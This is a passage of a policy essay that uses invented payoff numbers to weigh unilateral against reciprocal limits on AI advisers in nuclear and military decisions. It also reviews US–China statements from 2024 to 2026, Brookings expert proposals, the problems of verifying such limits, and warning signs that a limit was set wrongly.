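A reciprocal limit is the right choice in both of the earlier cases. gT + a is 62 in both, while e + h is 22 in the high-risk case and 3 in the low-risk case. A unilateral limit would make sense in the high-risk case only if a lead were worth less than a third of a point a month, instead of a whole point.

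A reciprocal limit is stable if breaking it does not pay. Let L now be the time from a breach until the other state has advisers in use too. Breaking the limit pays only if

L > (e + 2h − a) / (g + h/T)

A reciprocal limit holds if L is below the same threshold as for starting first, about 27 months in the high-risk case and three in the low-risk case. L includes both the time the other state takes to notice a breach and the time it takes to respond. If responding takes six months, the limit holds in the high-risk case as long as each state notices a breach within about 21 months. In the low-risk case, both states would gain from the limit, but six months is already above the threshold, so each would be tempted to break it even if the other noticed at once, unless the prospect of future racing deterred them.

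A state can shorten L by keeping a tested adviser ready but out of use. If each side could start using its adviser within a month, a limit in the low-risk case would hold as long as each noticed a breach within about two months. But a state with an adviser in reserve can also break the limit sooner and with less visible preparation. Elbaum's plan to give the Pentagon early access to new models would lengthen a rival's L, making an American breach more tempting and an agreement harder to reach.

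### Nuclear advice and routine summaries

The rules lead to opposite conclusions about two possible bans, one on AI advice about whether to use nuclear weapons and the other on AI-written summaries of routine intelligence. The numbers below are invented and cover five years.

| | Advice on using nuclear weapons | Summaries of routine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly gain from a lead (g) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
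| Joint gain (a) | 2 | 5 |
| Cost of own errors (e) | 10 | 1 |
| Risk to both states (h) | 12 | 0.5 |
| What A gets if both states use it | −32 | +3 |
| What A gets if only B uses it | −18 | −6.5 |
| Best choice for A | Unilateral limit | No limit |

For nuclear advice, g is small as long as both powers are confident they can retaliate. A government that feared losing its missiles in a first strike might put g much higher, and if it put g above a third of a point a month, it would no longer accept the ban alone. North Korea could therefore reasonably reject a ban that suited the United States.

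The choice also depends on how often leaders follow wrong advice. The West Point cadets did so 8.3% of the time, while other research suggests a figure nearer 70%. If the harms in the table assume 70% and shrink in proportion to the rate, then at the cadets' rate e would be about 1.2 and h about 1.4. The ban should then be reciprocal, and it would hold if each side could respond to a breach within about 16 months.

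The case for a unilateral American ban still looks good, because a president would find it harder to check the advice than the cadets did. The advice also shows little sign of being useful, since the models in the nuclear benchmark often gave different answers to the same question.

Summaries save staff time on both sides, and an analyst who doubts one can open the original report. With the other numbers unchanged, h would have to exceed 2, four times the figure in the table, before both states would gain from a ban. The most important estimate is how often a summary leaves out something important without anyone noticing. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the reader cannot see what is missing. A government could measure omissions by having analysts read a random sample of the originals.

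The two bans are harder to separate in practice than in the table. A report that missile units have left their bases might be routine one day and the main evidence for a nuclear alert the next. One remedy would be to allow AI summaries in ordinary work but require staff to show leaders the original reports whenever nuclear use is under discussion.

Other uses fall between these two. An adviser that interprets a rival's intentions in a naval standoff could give a state a valuable lead, but its mistakes could start a war. A reciprocal limit would be most useful for this kind of advice.

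### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

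The sentence covers who decides but not who advises. A president could read an AI-written recommendation to launch, agree with it and give the order without departing from the statement. An AI adviser could also estimate the probability of an incoming attack or draw up the list of options. To cover advice, the two governments would have to name the outputs they wanted to exclude, such as recommendations for or against nuclear use and rankings of options that include it.

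They also left open how to carry out the commitment. A year later, a commentary in Breaking Defense (2025) still urged President Trump and Xi to have their governments work out how to implement and verify the commitment. It noted that France and Britain had made similar statements.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again at the White House in September 2026. They set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification, and neither would restrain AI development in either country. Lonergan therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and accidental escalation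 less likely. In the payoff table, such measures could reduce h without requiring either state to give up its adviser.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

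This understanding goes beyond the 2024 statement because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations, but it still places no limit on AI advisers. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

Bessent added that the commitment had "nothing to do with competition". If so, a lead in the uses the commitment rules out is worth almost nothing, and each country could safely make that promise alone. Trump has warned that broad restraints on AI could give China an advantage. The two positions are compatible, because g may be close to zero for machines that launch major operations by themselves and large for planning tools.

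Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

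Conventional nuclear arms control is in worse condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Even so, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that there may be more room for agreement on AI in the nuclear domain than on other AI or nuclear questions. Under the choice rules, one possible reason is that a state gives up little by keeping AI out of nuclear decisions but would give up much more by cutting its arsenal or slowing its AI industry.

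### What experts have proposed

Two weeks before the September summit, the Brookings Institution published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which contains one American and one Chinese proposal. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wrote the proposals, and both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Baptista and Chen (2026) summarise the proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

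Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The reasoning is that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not know whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive AI responded automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistook this for an attack, the first could use the hotline to explain that the action was accidental or still under investigation.

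A hotline helps only if someone answers it in time. Baptista and Chen cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who says Chinese officials refused American calls after a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says no Chinese official wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An answer after that delay would be soon enough in a standoff that lasts weeks, but too late if leaders have 30 minutes to decide.

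Most of the Brookings proposals concern machines that act, so they would place few limits on AI advisers. Jiang's call for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" comes closer to covering them. Jiang warns that without a shared definition, both countries could use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. A definition could also set how much a person must know, and how much time they must have, before their approval counts as control.

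Agreement on terms has been slow. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams found that they needed two glossaries, one American and one Chinese, to understand each other (Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*). In October 2025 Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* reported that the teams had no agreed glossary, and that "meaningful human control" did not appear among the American terms. Until the two sides agree on what a limit covers, each could sincerely accuse the other of breaking it.

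Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals. China has an office that could negotiate them, since its foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, responsibility for AI is spread across the NSC, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient, because AI can distort the information people use and the choices they consider. Commanders under pressure might receive a list of options that leaves out more creative ones. Kimball wants military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits to check that they follow good practice. An audit could at least show whether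 an AI adviser produced any of the options on a leader's list, but no nuclear power has agreed to let outsiders conduct one.

### Why arms control is not ready for AI

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain why a treaty on military AI would be premature. They work at an American national laboratory and want AI researchers, their intended readers, to help develop the missing verification methods.

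The main example is the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Experts built a detector that could tell the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, without much disruption. Both sides could trust the result because it was a physical measurement that trained people could repeat.

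AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside language models, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. They take three further difficulties from an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons. AI is digital and needs no large, distinctive factories. It also changes so quickly that a treaty could be out of date before diplomats finished negotiating it.

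They conclude that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and they favour confidence-building measures in the meantime. Their conclusion is persuasive for any treaty that would depend on inspecting models. Even reliable inspection would not be enough for a ban on AI advice about nuclear use, because it would not show how officials used the models.

But the choice rules do not require verification to be certain. In the high-risk case, each side has about 21 months to notice a breach. In that time it might learn of one from purchasing records, intercepted messages, a defector or the way the rival's staff behaves in exercises. Nobody has tested how reliably such evidence would reveal the use of an adviser. An agreement that needed detection within two months would therefore be reckless, but one that could tolerate a delay of nearly two years might be worth trying. A unilateral limit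 that meets the second rule does not depend on verification, because it benefits the state that adopts it whatever the rival does.

### The case against limits

Opponents of limits can argue first that a rival might sign an agreement and then cheat. An AI adviser is much easier to hide than a MIRV flight test, and suspicion is already high. CNAS (2022) reported that neither the United States nor China trusted the other to keep people in control of nuclear systems.

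The payoff table shows how much secrecy matters. In the high-risk case, if each state could respond to a breach within six months, A should keep to the limit unless it thinks B is more than 86% likely to break it at once. If a breach by either side would go unnoticed for a year, a response would take 18 months and the threshold would fall to 46%, a level of suspicion that a government could reasonably have about a rival.

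This objection has no complete answer. A state can keep an adviser in reserve so that it can respond quickly, and it can confine reciprocal limits to uses where a year or two of cheating by the rival would do little damage. It should not accept a reciprocal limit merely because the rival has promised to observe it.

A second objection is that limits bind only open societies. If Congress banned a use of AI, American officials would face scrutiny from courts, auditors and journalists. American AI companies might also add their own rules, which is why the Pentagon now insists on "any lawful use" terms. China could quietly ignore the same ban. It would also notice an American breach sooner than the United States would notice a Chinese one, so it would be more tempted to cheat.

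China's leaders have some reasons of their own for restraint. Lonergan notes that they see AI as a possible danger to the Communist Party's hold on power as well as to international security. They also do not let junior officers answer a hotline without permission, so they are unlikely to want machines making decisions. These reasons are much weaker for AI advisers, which could strengthen the top leaders' control by giving them information that bypasses their subordinates. The objection therefore has a reasonable answer for autonomous weapons but only a partial one for advice.

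The last objection is that a limit can sacrifice joint gains. An adviser that recognised a false missile warning could save both countries, and a ban on nuclear advice might stop leaders from using it when they needed it most. If such an adviser were good enough, *a* would be large and the ban would be a mistake, even if no rival cheated.

One answer is to let the adviser give reasons to doubt a warning but ban it from confirming one or recommending the use of nuclear weapons. This would keep much of the benefit, but leaders might come to treat the absence of an objection as confirmation. If the adviser had challenged the last ten false alarms and did not challenge the next warning, leaders could hardly ignore the difference. The rule would work better if leaders learned how often the adviser had missed false alarms in tests.

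Governments could also ban an adviser from real nuclear decisions while testing it on simulated and historical crises. They would find out whether *a* is larger than they thought and have an adviser ready if the rival broke an agreement. The tests might look like preparations for a breach, so a reciprocal limit would have to specify which tests it allowed.

### Signs that the choice was wrong

A government will probably get some of its estimates wrong, so it should decide in advance what evidence would change its mind.

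| Sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The rival's commanders respond faster in exercises without making more mistakes | A lead is worth more than expected, and the limit may be too strict |
| In replays of past crises, an adviser catches false alarms that human staffs miss and raises few of its own | The joint gain is larger than expected, and the limit may be too strict |
| The state's own staff cannot do their work when the adviser is switched off | They have lost skills or numbers, and the limit is too loose |
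| Officials accept errors that testers have planted in the adviser's output | Wrong advice does more harm than expected, and the limit is too loose |
| Staff finish their analysis sooner, but leaders spend no longer deliberating | The adviser is speeding up the crisis instead of giving leaders time to think |
| The rival ignores the incident channel or will not say what its own limit covers | The reciprocal limit may be failing |

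Faster responses are the easiest of these signs to misread. A rival's staff might respond quickly because their AI adviser is good, because they have stopped checking its advice, or because they rehearsed the exercise. An observer should therefore look at the quality of the decisions as well as their speed. But a government will see much less of its rival's exercises than of its own.

The signs about a state's own staff are more dependable and easy to collect. Organisers of an exercise could switch the adviser off without notice for a day, or give half the teams an adviser with known faults and count how many of the faults those teams catch. If a staff that once needed 40 minutes for an assessment now needs two hours without the adviser, an outage or a cyberattack in a real crisis could leave leaders with no analysis.

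Imposing an unnecessary limit is probably also easier to undo than failing to impose a necessary one. A state that has kept a tested AI adviser in reserve could lift the limit within weeks or months. Rebuilding a staff that had forgotten how to work without an adviser would probably take years, because experienced analysts would have to train new ones.
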